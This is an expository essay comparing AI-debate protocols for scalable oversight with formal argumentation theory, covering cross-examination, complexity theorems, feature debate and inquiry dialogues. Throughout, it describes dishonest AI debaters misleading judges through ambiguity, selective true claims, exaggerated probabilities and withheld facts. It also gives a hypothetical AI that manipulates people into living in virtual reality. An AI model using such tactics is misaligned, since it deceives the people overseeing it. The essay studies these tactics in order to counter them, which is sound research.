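The original rules for AI debate were much simpler. Debaters took turns making short statements, and a judge gave a verdict at the end. *Writeup*, a 2020 AI Alignment Forum post by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes what happened when people debated under similar rules. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles (for example, whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts). One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

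Free-form debates fell short of this, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or stall by asking another. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. The researchers therefore began to add rules, and their later post, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, pairs each problem with its remedy.

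By 2020, a debate ran in rounds. Both debaters argued at the same time, each making two to four claims in at most 250 characters. Each then objected to parts of the other's argument. A debater could challenge an objection or concede it, and a conceded objection became part of the argument. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and this repeated to a fixed depth. The judge decided who won the last, narrowest round, and that debater won the debate.

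| | Prakken's models | Irving and colleagues | Barnes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Claim, ask why, argue, concede, retract, question | Short statements in free text | Claims, objections, concessions, challenges, cross-examination |
| Path through the argument | A tree, with returns to earlier moves | One path | One path, by way of a single objection per round |
| Attack on a step of reasoning | Undercutting counterargument | No separate move | Objection to an argument's structure |
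| Holding speakers to their words | Commitments and surrenders | Left to the opponent and judge | Questions to an earlier copy of the speaker |
| Judge's part | Rules on burdens and evidence, then decides by argument | Picks a winner at the end | Decides the last round |
| End | No legal move left, or the judge stops it | Fixed limit | Fixed depth, or no objection in dispute |

Much of the new structure has a close equivalent in the older work. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make several true claims that together gave a false impression, leaving the honest debater no false claim to object to. To fix this, they added a question to every round: given these claims, which answer is better? The honest debater could then take the debate to that question and explain why the claims were misleading. Such an explanation is what Pollock called an undercutting attack, and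 Prakken's protocol allows it.

The instructions for judges also resemble Mackenzie's rule about silence. If a round ends with no objection still in dispute, the judge should assume that the remaining claims have no obvious objections. The judge may treat anything both debaters agree on as true, assuming that at least one of them is honest. Barnes and Christiano's experiments also included a "question-definer", who settles what the original question means without seeing the debate. The question-definer's answers work like Prakken's context, since the debaters may not dispute them.

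Someone who had read Walton and Krabbe or Prakken in 2019 would probably have started with separate moves for conceding, challenging and attacking an inference, and skipped some of the free-form debates. That reading would not have settled everything. Barnes and colleagues considered "various formal argumentation styles" but don't say which. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, still described debate protocols as a "less explored facet" of the research and looked to American policy debate, a form of competitive student debating, for ready-made rules.

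### Where the rules part ways

The largest difference is whether debaters can return to earlier points. Prakken's players can. Olga, for example, could still return to the airbags after moving on to the car's top speed. Prakken wanted this freedom but acknowledged that it can make dialogues very long and let a player put off losing by continuing to attack. Barnes and colleagues' debaters follow a single line of objection and never return to earlier points, so an honest debater who pursues the wrong objection loses, even if a better one was available three rounds earlier. This restriction leaves the judge only a small dispute to settle in those ten minutes.

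Both fields also have to deal with repetition, but they do it differently. Prakken observed that a listener can keep asking "why?" forever unless the premises must come from a fixed set. Argumentation researchers usually prohibit loops. In one of Prakken's games, the proponent may not use an argument twice against the same target. Barnes and Christiano instead required a debater who wants another round to offer a small part of his score for it. If neither debater makes an offer, the debate ends, and if both do, chance decides who chooses the next topic. A prohibition requires someone to recognise a repeated argument, which is easy in a formal language but harder when the speaker has reworded it.

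The AI researchers went furthest beyond the older models with cross-examination, which deals with ambiguity, a problem the more rigid formats had made worse. In their example, a dishonest debater says that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When pressed, he says that five of them are no greater than 10 (there are four), and when pressed again, that two lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, this last claim is true, because 5 and 7 are both prime, but he has counted 5 twice, since it is also one of the three primes up to 5. If "between" excludes 5, the numbers would add up, but the claim is false. As long as nobody makes him define the word, he can choose whichever meaning suits the part under attack.

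With cross-examination, the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was attacked later, so it can't shape its answer to fit. In the example, the copy answers that "between 5 and 10" means more than 5 and at most 10, and the honest debater attacks the false count. If the copy's answers vary, the honest debater can ask several times and show the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. They also proved that, in an idealised version with perfect players, it lets debate settle a class of problems believed to be much larger than the class debate can settle without it.

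A record of commitments would not have done the same, because it would only hold the debater to the words "between 5 and 10", and the dispute is over what they mean. Demanding that he resolve an inconsistency would also fail, because nothing he said is inconsistent until somebody interprets the phrase. Prakken avoids this problem by assuming that each statement in his topic language has one meaning. In the adjudication paper, he also allows only fully explicit arguments and leaves the unstated parts of ordinary arguments for a separate study.

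Prakken also acknowledged that courtroom cross-examination fits his framework badly. In his example, a witness says that the suspect was at home with her on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether she is a student, and then whether that day was in the summer holiday. She says yes to both, and he challenges her by asking whether students are all away in the summer. The early questions attack nothing, so a rule that every move must be relevant would forbid them, although their purpose is to extract the commitments that trap her. Walton and Krabbe's system permits such questions, but it also lets speakers wander.

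Nobody can restore a human witness to an earlier state, so lawyers and philosophers had no reason to write a rule that depends on doing so. Barnes and colleagues had to imitate the rule for human players. They could go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent, or bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part and compare the teammate's answer with the debater's.

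The remaining novelties concern probability. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 percent and the dishonest one says 99.99. A judge who picks whichever figure was closer to the actual outcome will favour the exaggeration 98 times out of 100, so training on wins would teach exaggeration. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a scoring rule under which a debater does best on average by giving accurate probabilities. With a logarithmic score, for example, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 points relative to the honest debater when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. Over a hundred such claims, he gains about 2 points and loses more than 10.

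A companion rule deals with claims that depend on each other. An honest debater may be sure that one of two claims is false without knowing which. If she gives each a 50 percent chance, the judge can't tell that they exclude each other. Under the rule, she should instead say that the first has a 50 percent chance and that the second has no chance if the first is true. Prakken's review chapter lists probabilistic reasoning among the things that dialogue systems had yet to incorporate.

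### What a win establishes

Argumentation research also has a theorem connecting the rules of dialogue with the theory of which arguments ought to win. Prakken proved it in 2005 for several of his protocols, and AI debate researchers had no theorem of this kind for arguments in prose. As a dialogue proceeds, its arguments and counterarguments form a graph much like Dung's. The theorem concerns the graph that remains after removing every argument with a premise that someone has disputed and nobody has defended. The opening claim is "in", and its proponent is winning, exactly when this remaining graph contains an acceptable argument for the claim under grounded semantics.

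In the exchange between the engineer and the councillor, the graph contains A, B and C, and its grounded extension is {A, C}. Marking each reply in or out agrees with this and shows that the engineer is winning. An onlooker can therefore keep score by marking replies, without computing any extension, and still get the result that the arguments support.

One of the theorem's two conditions is that nobody surrenders, because people can give in when they don't have to. Suppose the engineer never thinks of the register, and the councillor, tired of the meeting, concedes that the bridge is safe. The engineer's claim is now permanently in, although the graph contains only A and the councillor's unanswered objection B.

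The dialogue must also be logically complete, which means that neither side could make a further relevant argument from the premises already stated. Suppose the engineer mentions that the inspection took place in June, and later that the inspector's certificate expired in March. The councillor can now show that the certificate had lapsed before the inspection. If she doesn't connect the two remarks, the engineer wins even though his own statements should have lost him the debate. AI debates can't meet this condition, because a debate that follows one path to save the judge time leaves most of the possible arguments unmade.

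Even with both conditions met, the theorem is only about what people said. If the clerk did copy the entry from the wrong file, but nobody knows or nobody mentions it, the engineer deserves to win by the rules and the bridge may still be unsafe. Some argumentation researchers also asked whether outcomes match what the participants believe. Simon Parsons and Peter McBurney showed that under one protocol, if both sides end up committed to a claim, then their combined beliefs support it. Parsons and other colleagues showed that this does not hold under another protocol.

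Prakken gives an example of how it can fail in a system where speakers may say only what they have grounds for, and listeners reason from the other side's statements as well as their own beliefs. In a version of his example adapted to the bridge, the engineer thinks the bridge is safe because the inspector passed it. The councillor believes the inspector never passed it, but has no separate reason to think the bridge unsafe. The engineer says only that the bridge is safe. His word gives her an argument for that conclusion, and she has none against it, so the rules oblige her to agree. Her one relevant piece of information, that the inspector never passed the bridge, never comes up. Prakken suggests that listeners should reason only from their own beliefs and commitments, or should know how reliable each source is. A judge in an AI debate has less to go on than the councillor, since the debaters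 know more about the subject and at least one of them may have a reason to mislead.

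## The case that AI debate needed a different theory

With Prakken's theorem, an onlooker can work out who deserves to win, given the arguments people have made. Irving and colleagues instead wanted to know how much a judge can learn about a question that has more possible arguments than anyone could write down, after hearing only a tiny part of them. They turned to complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems.

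### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program of modest computing power and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. On its own, the program can solve any problem in the class P, which contains the problems whose solving time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

Even one AI system can help a judge a lot, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Suppose a delivery company asks whether a driver can visit 50 towns in under 2,000 kilometres. Finding such a route may take an enormous search, but if the AI system proposes one, the judge only has to add up the distances. Problems whose answers are easy to check in this way form the class NP.

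Finding the shortest route is harder, since examining one route doesn't show whether a shorter one exists. In a debate, Alice names a route and Bob tries to name a shorter one. If he succeeds, she loses, so she can be sure of winning only by naming the shortest route. The judge only has to add up the distances on the two routes. Alice's claim has the form "there is an x such that, for every y", where x is her statement and y is Bob's reply.

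Each further statement adds a link to this chain. Alice has a claim such that, for every reply Bob can make, she has an answer, and so on until the last statement leaves something easy to check. Complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input, as a chain of this kind whose length also grows polynomially. So for any such question there is a judge with modest computing power and a debate that Alice can win against every opponent exactly when the answer is yes. PSPACE contains NP and, most theorists believe, much more, including the problem of deciding who wins a complicated board game with a limited number of turns.

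Irving and colleagues' example of counting prime numbers shows why the judge only needs to check the end of the debate. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15. There are six, but Alice claims seven. She must say how many lie in each half of the range. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and she splits that half in turn.

| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's total | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
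|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0 to 7, 3 in 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 in 8 to 11, 2 in 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12 to 13, 1 in 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 4 | 14 to 15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. Before that, the judge only had to check that each pair of numbers added up to the total above it. Two true counts can't add up to a false total, so Alice has to give at least one false count at every step. If she had said six, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. The ranges are exact, so she can't use the ambiguity that Barnes and Christiano's dishonest debater found in the word "between". If the question covered every number of up to 200 binary digits, the debate would take 200 rounds, although the range contains more than 10^60 numbers.

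Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only". They hoped that the power of the AI systems and the quality of their training, rather than supervision, would limit what people could safely get from them. But the theorem assumes perfect players and works most neatly when the parts of an answer combine by something as simple as addition. They were unsure whether it would hold for a judge weighing many kinds of evidence. They also left open a problem involving chance. If Alice simulates the weather hour by hour, she can choose one plausible gust after another until she reaches an unlikely storm, and Bob can't point to any single hour that is wrong.

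### A finished graph and an unwritten one

The user of a Dung framework starts with the complete set of arguments and attacks. *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models* (Gaggl, Linsbichler and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in which each program received a list of arguments and attacks and had to find the extensions. Programs earned one point for a right answer and lost five for a wrong one.

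For a finished framework, the grounded extension is easy to compute. Deciding whether it contains a given argument is P-complete, meaning the problem is in P and as hard as any problem in P. The procedure used on the bridge example never needs more rounds than there are arguments.

Preferred semantics is less cautious and harder to compute. A preferred extension is a set of arguments that is conflict-free, defends all its members and can't be enlarged without losing one of those properties. In the version of the bridge dispute where B (the inspector was not certified) and C (the register shows a certificate) attack each other, the grounded extension is empty, but there are two preferred extensions. One contains only B, and the other contains C and A, the argument that the bridge is safe. Twenty separate pairs of arguments that attack each other in this way would produce more than a million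 preferred extensions. Deciding whether at least one preferred extension contains a given argument is NP-complete.

Deciding whether every preferred extension contains a given argument is harder still, and it has the same form as a two-statement debate in which the opponent speaks first. Suppose Bob denies that A is in every preferred extension. He names a set that defends itself and leaves A out, such as the set containing only B. Alice must then enlarge his set without creating a conflict or leaving a member undefended. If she can, his set was not a preferred extension and he loses. Here she can't, because B conflicts with both A and C. Under these semantics, a question about a finished framework needs at most two statements, while Irving and colleagues' theorem allows as many as the question requires.

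The comparison is a little unfair, because argumentation researchers measure difficulty against the size of the graph, while debate researchers measure it against the length of the question. Irving and colleagues' tree of possible debates could serve as a Dung framework in which each statement attacks the one before it, and the judge's verdict at each ending decides whether the last statement stands. Alice's opening claim would then be in the grounded extension exactly when she has a winning strategy, so both theories give the same winner. But the graph can be too large to write out. If a debater has ten possible statements at each of 20 turns, there are 10^20 endings, and a computer that examined a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. A debate avoids this because two strong players together choose a single path through the tree.

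Xu and Luo (2026), in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*, study infinite frameworks, which nobody can write out in full. Each argument has finitely many attackers, and a program lists them on request. Even grounded acceptance then becomes as hard as the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a computer program will ever stop. A search will eventually confirm that an argument is in the grounded extension if it is, but may never end if it isn't. Xu and Luo proved that deciding whether the grounded extension contains any arguments is equally hard. These results concern what one reasoner can compute alone, whereas Irving and colleagues asked what a reasoner can check when two strong opponents do the searching.

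### Two reasons for setting Dung aside

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey set aside the literature associated with Dung, preferring Prakken's account of persuasion dialogue. They said Dung's literature focuses on non-monotonic reasoning, which they explained as reasoning in which people can retract claims. They also said it takes the language of a debate and the structure of its arguments as given, whereas they wanted to study how arguments relate to the world.

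The first reason conflates retracting a claim with a conclusion ceasing to hold. In non-monotonic reasoning, a conclusion can stop holding without anyone retracting a claim, as the engineer's did when the clerk's copying error was discovered. AI debate depends on such reversals, including the judge's changes of mind about Bali and Alaska.

Their objection makes more sense when applied to the debaters. In Irving and colleagues' design, a debater who changes its answer from Alaska to Hawaii loses, so a theory of how speakers revise their claims would have little to describe. The objection also makes sense for mathematics, since no later discovery will make 15 prime. However, Kovařík and Carey also wanted debates about which restaurant to visit and which of two immigration policies is better for society, and on such questions a better argument can always defeat a good one. Prakken's systems,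 which they preferred, include a move for retracting claims.

The second reason is correct about Dung's framework on its own, where A, B and C are only labels and nothing determines whether B really attacks A. But the framework is often one stage of a longer process. Structured argumentation starts from a knowledge base of facts and rules and constructs the arguments and attacks from it. In the bridge example, the knowledge base might contain the fact that an inspector passed the bridge, a rule that such bridges are normally safe, and another rule that an uncertified inspector's approval doesn't count. A program could then build A and B and work out that B attacks A. Gaggl and colleagues note that the best-known systems of this type, ASPIC+ and assumption-based argumentation, often use Dung's frameworks to define which conclusions stand.

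Having to build the arguments also changes the complexity. *The complexity of the warranted formula problem in propositional argumentation* (Hirsch and Gorogiannis, 2010) studies arguments that deduce a claim from a set of premises by ordinary logic. In the paper, an argument is warranted if each of its counterarguments is defeated by a warranted counterargument. This definition is recursive in the same way as Irving and colleagues' chain, because every objection must have a reply that survives every further objection. Checking whether a claim is warranted is PSPACE-complete, so it is one of the hardest problems in the class that debate can settle.

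That is bad news for someone who has to work out the answer alone. But Irving and colleagues' theorem covers every PSPACE problem, so two perfect debaters could show a weak judge whether a large knowledge base warrants a claim. Argumentation theory would define which claim should win, and debate would be a way to check it. Kovařík and Carey's second reason therefore doesn't justify ignoring the whole field.

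Part of the case still stands, though. Someone has to write the knowledge base, and a claim can be fully warranted by false premises. Kovařík and Carey wanted to connect arguments to the world, whereas structured argumentation connects them only to premises.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey made truth a separate part of their model. The state of the world fixes the correct answer before the debate begins, and the error of a debate is the distance between the winning answer and the correct one. The grounded extension of a framework can't be wrong about the arguments in it, but a debate in this model can be orderly and still reach the wrong answer.

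Their simplest version is feature debate. The world is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each statement reveals the value of one feature. Debaters don't lie about features, because the judge could check a disputed one and punish the liar. The judge starts with the correct probability for each possible world and updates these probabilities after each statement. Each debater's reward depends on how much closer their answer is to the judge's final belief than the opponent's answer is.

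Suppose a bridge is safe only if its deck, cables and foundations are all sound, and that all three are sound. Before the debate, the judge thinks each part is equally likely to be sound or unsound, regardless of the condition of the others. Each debater may make two statements.

Before the debate, the judge puts the chance that the bridge is safe at 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The honest debater reveals that the deck is sound, which raises the estimate to 1/4. The opponent mentions the colour of the railings, which doesn't change it. The honest debater reveals that the cables are sound, which raises it to 1/2. The opponent mentions the lamp posts, and the debate ends with the judge's estimate still at 1/2, although the bridge is safe and both debaters know it. The result is the same if the opponent speaks first.

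If the honest debater had answered "certainly safe" and the opponent "certainly not", they would tie, since both answers are equally far from the judge's estimate of one half. A debater who answered "one chance in two" would beat either of them, so training on wins would teach both systems to give that answer about a sound bridge. The problem gets worse with more parts. With ten sound parts and two statements per debater, the judge would put the chance that the bridge is safe at 1/256. The honest debater can be sure of convincing the judge only with enough statements to reveal every relevant feature.

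Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs far more statements than the other. But the judge in feature debate treats the revealed features as if they had come up by chance, though the debaters chose them. A judge who considered that choice would wonder why the opponent talked about railings, since the opponent could have won by saying the foundations were unsound if they were. Mackenzie's rule that silence implies consent would also solve the problem, and so would a richer language in which the honest debater could claim in one statement that all three parts are sound. The opponent would then have to name an unsound part, and the judge would check it. Kovařík and Carey recognised that debates would often be much shorter if debaters could make such general claims and be held to them.

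Other questions produce unstable debates, in which the outcome remains uncertain until the very end. Suppose a lamp is wired to three switches so that it is on whenever an odd number of them are up. All three are up, so the lamp is on. A judge who thinks each switch is as likely to be up as down will put the chance that the lamp is on at one half until someone reveals all three, because any switch still hidden could change the answer.

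Suppose instead that switches are rarely up, say one time in a hundred. Before hearing anything, the judge gives the lamp a 3 percent chance of being on. That estimate rises to 98 percent when the judge learns that the first switch is up, falls to 1 percent after the second, and reaches 100 percent after the third. After each of the first two statements the judge is very confident, and the next statement reverses the verdict.

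A supervisor can detect this kind of failure without knowing the correct answer, by changing who speaks last. If each debater makes one statement and both play well, the judge in this example ends at about 98 percent when the debater arguing for "on" goes last, and at about 3 percent when the other does. Every answer between these two figures is equally good for a debater who doesn't know the speaking order in advance. Whatever the correct answer is, at least one of those answers must be wrong by half the gap or more. But the absence of a gap doesn't show that the judge is right. In the bridge example, the judge ends at one half in either order and is still wrong.

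Distracting evidence can also make a debate fail. One debater raises a rare problem but leaves out its equally rare solution. In the bridge example, the opponent might mention a crack in the west tower without adding that engineers repaired it last month. The judge, who had no reason to think about cracks before, now thinks the bridge is unsafe, and the honest debater has to use a statement to explain the repair. Some problems take several statements to explain away, so one remark can use up most of the honest debater's time. If the judge runs out of patience before the explanation is finished, the misleading impression remains.

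Debate works better when each argument is a separate piece of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. The order of speaking then makes no difference, and each side should present its strongest evidence. Errors come from evidence that nobody had time to present. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, three facts in favour each multiply the odds by four, and one fact against divides them by 16. All four facts together give odds of four to one, or a probability of 80 percent. But if each side can make only two statements, the favourable side can present only two of its three facts, and the judge ends at 50 percent.

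Feature debate leaves out most of what makes real arguments difficult, including lies, vague words and judges who reason badly. This makes its failures more significant, because they occur even though nobody lies and the judge updates correctly on each fact.

### Debaters with limited time

The 2018 theorem also assumed that debaters can compute anything. In the prime-counting debate, Alice must know the exact count to answer honestly, and Bob must know it to catch a lie. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the fastest method Irving and colleagues knew of would take about 10^30 steps, so a real AI system would have to guess.

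*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires that honesty be a winning strategy for a debater who does little more computing than the problem itself needs, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. This is a mathematical version of the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The number of human judgments must also stay fixed no matter how long the work is. The simplest protocol that meets both conditions uses cross-examination. One debater writes out every step of the work, the other points to one step as a mistake, and the judge looks only at that step.

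This research also gives a theoretical reason for having an opponent. Complexity theorists had shown that a single untrusted system can convince a fast judge of the answer to any PSPACE question. But those proofs need an exact mathematical definition of the problem, and many tasks depend on human judgment, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear. If theorists model human judgment as a black box that systems can consult but not look inside, the general theorems about single systems fail, but a judge can still efficiently check the work of two competing systems.

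Human judgment also varies from person to person, so the researchers extended their protocol to uncertain judgments. In their example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine improves learning in college students and excludes one for a clear flaw in method. It must state the probability that a person would agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If the second system objects, human raters look at the study. The first system wins if close to 75% of them agree that the flaw is there, and otherwise it loses.

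The same protocol deals with the invented storm. Whenever an outcome depends on chance, each system picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole-number part of the sum, so 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.5. If Alice has put the chance of a gust at 0.3, a result above 0.3, such as 0.5, means there is no gust. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't steer the outcome.

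The guarantee requires stability, meaning that a small change in how people judge the individual steps produces only a small change in the final answer. The number of judgments grows with the square of a constant, K, that measures this sensitivity, and it is large even when K is small. With K equal to 1, the constants printed in the protocol would have the judge collect about 20 million opinions on the single disputed step. The researchers also checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean, using different constants, but they were proving that the number doesn't grow with the length of the work, not that it is small enough to be practical.

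The theorems also cover only work that a person could check by reading every step, given enough time. Obfuscated arguments, whose flaws nobody can locate in reasonable time, remain a problem for reasoning that no person could follow however much time they had.

### How much the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's effort by how many bits (0s or 1s) the judge reads. Suppose a computation runs on a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two inputs into one output. Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes about 20 bits for a circuit of a million gates, and then Alice's three values for that gate, its output and two inputs.

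The researchers applied this method to the judge's evaluation of a debate. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out each step that the judge's program would take in evaluating it, and Bob names a step that she got wrong. The judge checks that step without evaluating the debate. They proved that, for any question in PSPACE, a judge using this method needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

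A judge can't do much better. Each bit read can send the judge to one of two places next, so across all possible debates, a judge who reads 20 bits can reach only about a million places. That isn't enough if the answer depends on every bit of a longer input. The paper's conclusion gives "around 20 queries" for an input of a million bits, but 20 is the minimum. By the paper's formula, a circuit of a trillion gates would still need only about 43 queries.

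These figures depend on debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose reasoning Alice can write out gate by gate, which she can't do for a human judge. The researchers leave open how much changes when the debaters can't see how the judge works, and whether debates between actual language models would need as little reading.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* goes back to treating human judgment as a black box. In its example, people would accept a statistical assumption if most of the published papers on it were correct and supported it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the assumption lacks majority support, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one of them at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If he checks ten, he has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

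If she says that 50 of the 99 papers support it, a single false claim would overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets him object that her case is too sensitive to small errors. If he can show this, she loses, so she has to support her claim in a way that can survive a few mistakes.

Each paper may need support of its own, so the debate continues into the details. If Bob has a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each of three levels, he reaches a flaw that a person can see about once in 64 debates. Running about 200 debates would give a 95 percent chance of catching Alice, while checking everything would mean examining nearly a million claims. Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Its predecessor, prover-estimator debate, offered a weaker guarantee that held only on average.

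The researchers also proved that, for questions that break down in this way, no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box. A better one would have to use some knowledge of how human judgment is structured. Argumentation research might supply some of that knowledge, since it has detailed accounts of which reasons defeat which others. But a theorem would need an account that predicts what real judges accept, and a formal semantics only defines what they ought to accept.

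### When the debaters don't know the judge

All the theory so far assumes that the debaters know what the judge will accept, but in training they have to find out. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that there may be a winning strategy that no system can learn. They also doubt that future AI systems will differ from people mainly in computing power, because no physical computer is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems efficiently. Such systems are more likely to have learned things about the world that people haven't. If so, the 2018 theorem's debaters, which have unlimited computing power, are a poor model of them.

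In Lechner and colleagues' model, questions arrive one at a time. One debater proposes a yes-or-no answer, the two argue, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. The debaters see the verdict but never learn the correct answer. The researchers count how many wrong answers the first debater proposes.

In ordinary learning of this type, a system shown correct answers with a few errors ends up wrong about as often as its teacher. When it learns from debate, a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many more wrong answers. For some problems, the number of wrong answers grows in proportion to the number of wrong verdicts times the number of mistakes the system would have made with a perfect judge. Its error rate may never fall to the judge's.

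Lechner and colleagues also found problems that debaters can't learn when they argue against each other, but can learn after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate. The debaters' only feedback is the verdict, and a debater who is trying to win has no reason to choose the arguments whose verdicts would be most informative. When they cooperate, the second debater raises objections to help the judge reach the right conclusion. This requires both debaters to aim for the right answer. The 2018 proposal made them compete because a supervisor can't count on that.

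## The case for joint inquiry instead of a contest

Some argumentation researchers think that people and AI systems should reason together in inquiry dialogues instead of competing in persuasion dialogues. Most of them were not writing about supervising AI systems, but their view implies an objection to AI debate. A debater trained to win has no reason to mention a fact that helps the other side, even when the judge needs it and the opponent has missed it.

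### Why people reason better in company

The psychological part of the case comes from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that human reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments. Listeners risk being misled, so they examine a speaker's reasons and look for counterarguments, especially when they don't trust the speaker. Speakers therefore need good reasons to convince them. According to this theory, people reason badly alone because they look for support for what they already think and choose whatever is easiest to justify to others. Discussion helps because the other person looks for objections.

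Modgil, in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, applied the theory to AI alignment. Other researchers had proposed that AI systems learn human values by watching people and asking them questions. Modgil objected that people don't always behave ethically and often don't know what is right, especially when a technology is new. He imagined that an AI system meant to make people as happy as possible might conclude that happiness depends more on brain chemistry than on circumstances, and manipulate people into living more and more of their lives in virtual reality. People would have to argue about whether that was acceptable, as a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock argued about fertility treatment before a 1990 law regulated it. Modgil wanted AI systems to take part in such arguments, contributing information and foresight while people contributed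 their values.

He recognised that the benefits of reasoning together depend on a shared interest in the truth or the right decision. Without that shared interest, Mercier and Sperber's theory describes a situation closer to an AI debate, in which a wary listener tests the reasons of speakers who may want to manipulate her. So the psychology supports joint inquiry mainly among people who already have good reason to trust one another's motives.

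### How inquiry differs from persuasion

Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) turned this into a research programme in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*. They noted that most formal work on dialogue concerns persuasion, which they called "clearly unsuitable" for joint reasoning because it is adversarial. They were criticising dialogue games like Prakken's and don't mention AI debate or cite Irving and colleagues, so extending their objection to AI debate is an inference.

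AI debate is often a harsher contest than formal persuasion dialogue. In the dialogues of *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), a speaker wins when the opponent concedes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instructs its AI debaters not to concede and calls winning their "primary objective".

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues list several formal differences between persuasion dialogues and inquiries. In a persuasion dialogue, each party constructs its own arguments and can't attack them. In an inquiry, several participants can build one argument from pieces that each holds, and a participant can attack its own arguments. The theory also assumes that participants are honest and exhaustive, meaning they make every contribution the rules allow.

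Black and Hunter, in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, published in 2009, show how this works with a medical example. One program holds a patient's records, and another advises her breast surgeon. The patient's program knows that she has breast pain, that the pain doesn't follow her monthly cycle, and that she is pregnant. The surgeon's program knows two rules: pain of this kind calls for a mammogram, and pregnancy rules one out. (Black and Hunter warn readers not to rely on the medicine.)

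The surgeon's program opens an inquiry into whether the patient should have a mammogram. Neither program can yet argue for a mammogram, so the surgeon's program opens a smaller inquiry into its rule about pain. The patient's program reports the pain and its pattern, and the surgeon's program uses these facts and the rule to argue for a mammogram. The surgeon's program then opens an inquiry into its rule about pregnancy, finds that the patient is pregnant, and argues against a mammogram. Each belief has a rank, and an argument is only as strong as its lowest-ranked belief. The rule about pain ranks below every belief in the argument against a mammogram, so the argument for a mammogram fails.

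The surgeon's program has built an argument and then defeated it with another, which a party to a persuasion dialogue would not do. It needed the facts from the patient's program to make each argument.

Both programs follow a fixed strategy. A program states any relevant argument it can construct. If it has none, it opens a smaller inquiry into a relevant rule it knows, and if it has no such rule, it offers to close. The dialogue ends when both offer to close. Black and Hunter proved that every such dialogue ends, and that it reaches the same verdict on the argument under examination as a single reasoner with both programs' beliefs would. They preferred this to merging the two sets of beliefs because medical records are private and the sets may be very large.

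The guarantee depends on the strategy. Suppose the patient's program has the mammogram as its goal and doesn't mention the pregnancy. It breaks no rule, because a participant may always offer to close. The argument for a mammogram then stands, and the surgeon's program can't tell whether the patient isn't pregnant or her program is hiding the pregnancy.

Black and Hunter ruled this out by assumption, since they were designing for a cooperative setting. They also observed that Prakken's persuasion system produces very similar dialogues, and differs in how the participants choose among the permitted moves. An observer can check whether a move follows the rules, which refer only to what the participants have said in public, but not whether it follows the strategy, which depends on their private beliefs. A supervisor could therefore make two AI systems follow the rules of an inquiry without knowing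 whether they were conducting one.

This model is also difficult to use for supervision. Black and Hunter point out that pooling beliefs is the ideal only if the participants have similar expertise. When a medical student discusses a diagnosis with a consultant, the best outcome might be the one the consultant would reach without the student's beliefs. A supervisor who knows less than the AI system is in the student's position, except that the AI system may be untrustworthy.

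Formal inquiry remains a small subject. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues called work on it sparse and named Black and Hunter's system as an exception. Some work continues, including *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025).

### Argument schemes and critical questions

Black and Hunter's programs exchange logical formulas, but people talk in ordinary sentences and leave things out. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want to bridge this gap with Walton's argument schemes, which they treat as fill-in templates. In the scheme for arguing about actions, which comes with sixteen critical questions, a speaker argues roughly that in these circumstances, this action will achieve this goal and so promote this value.

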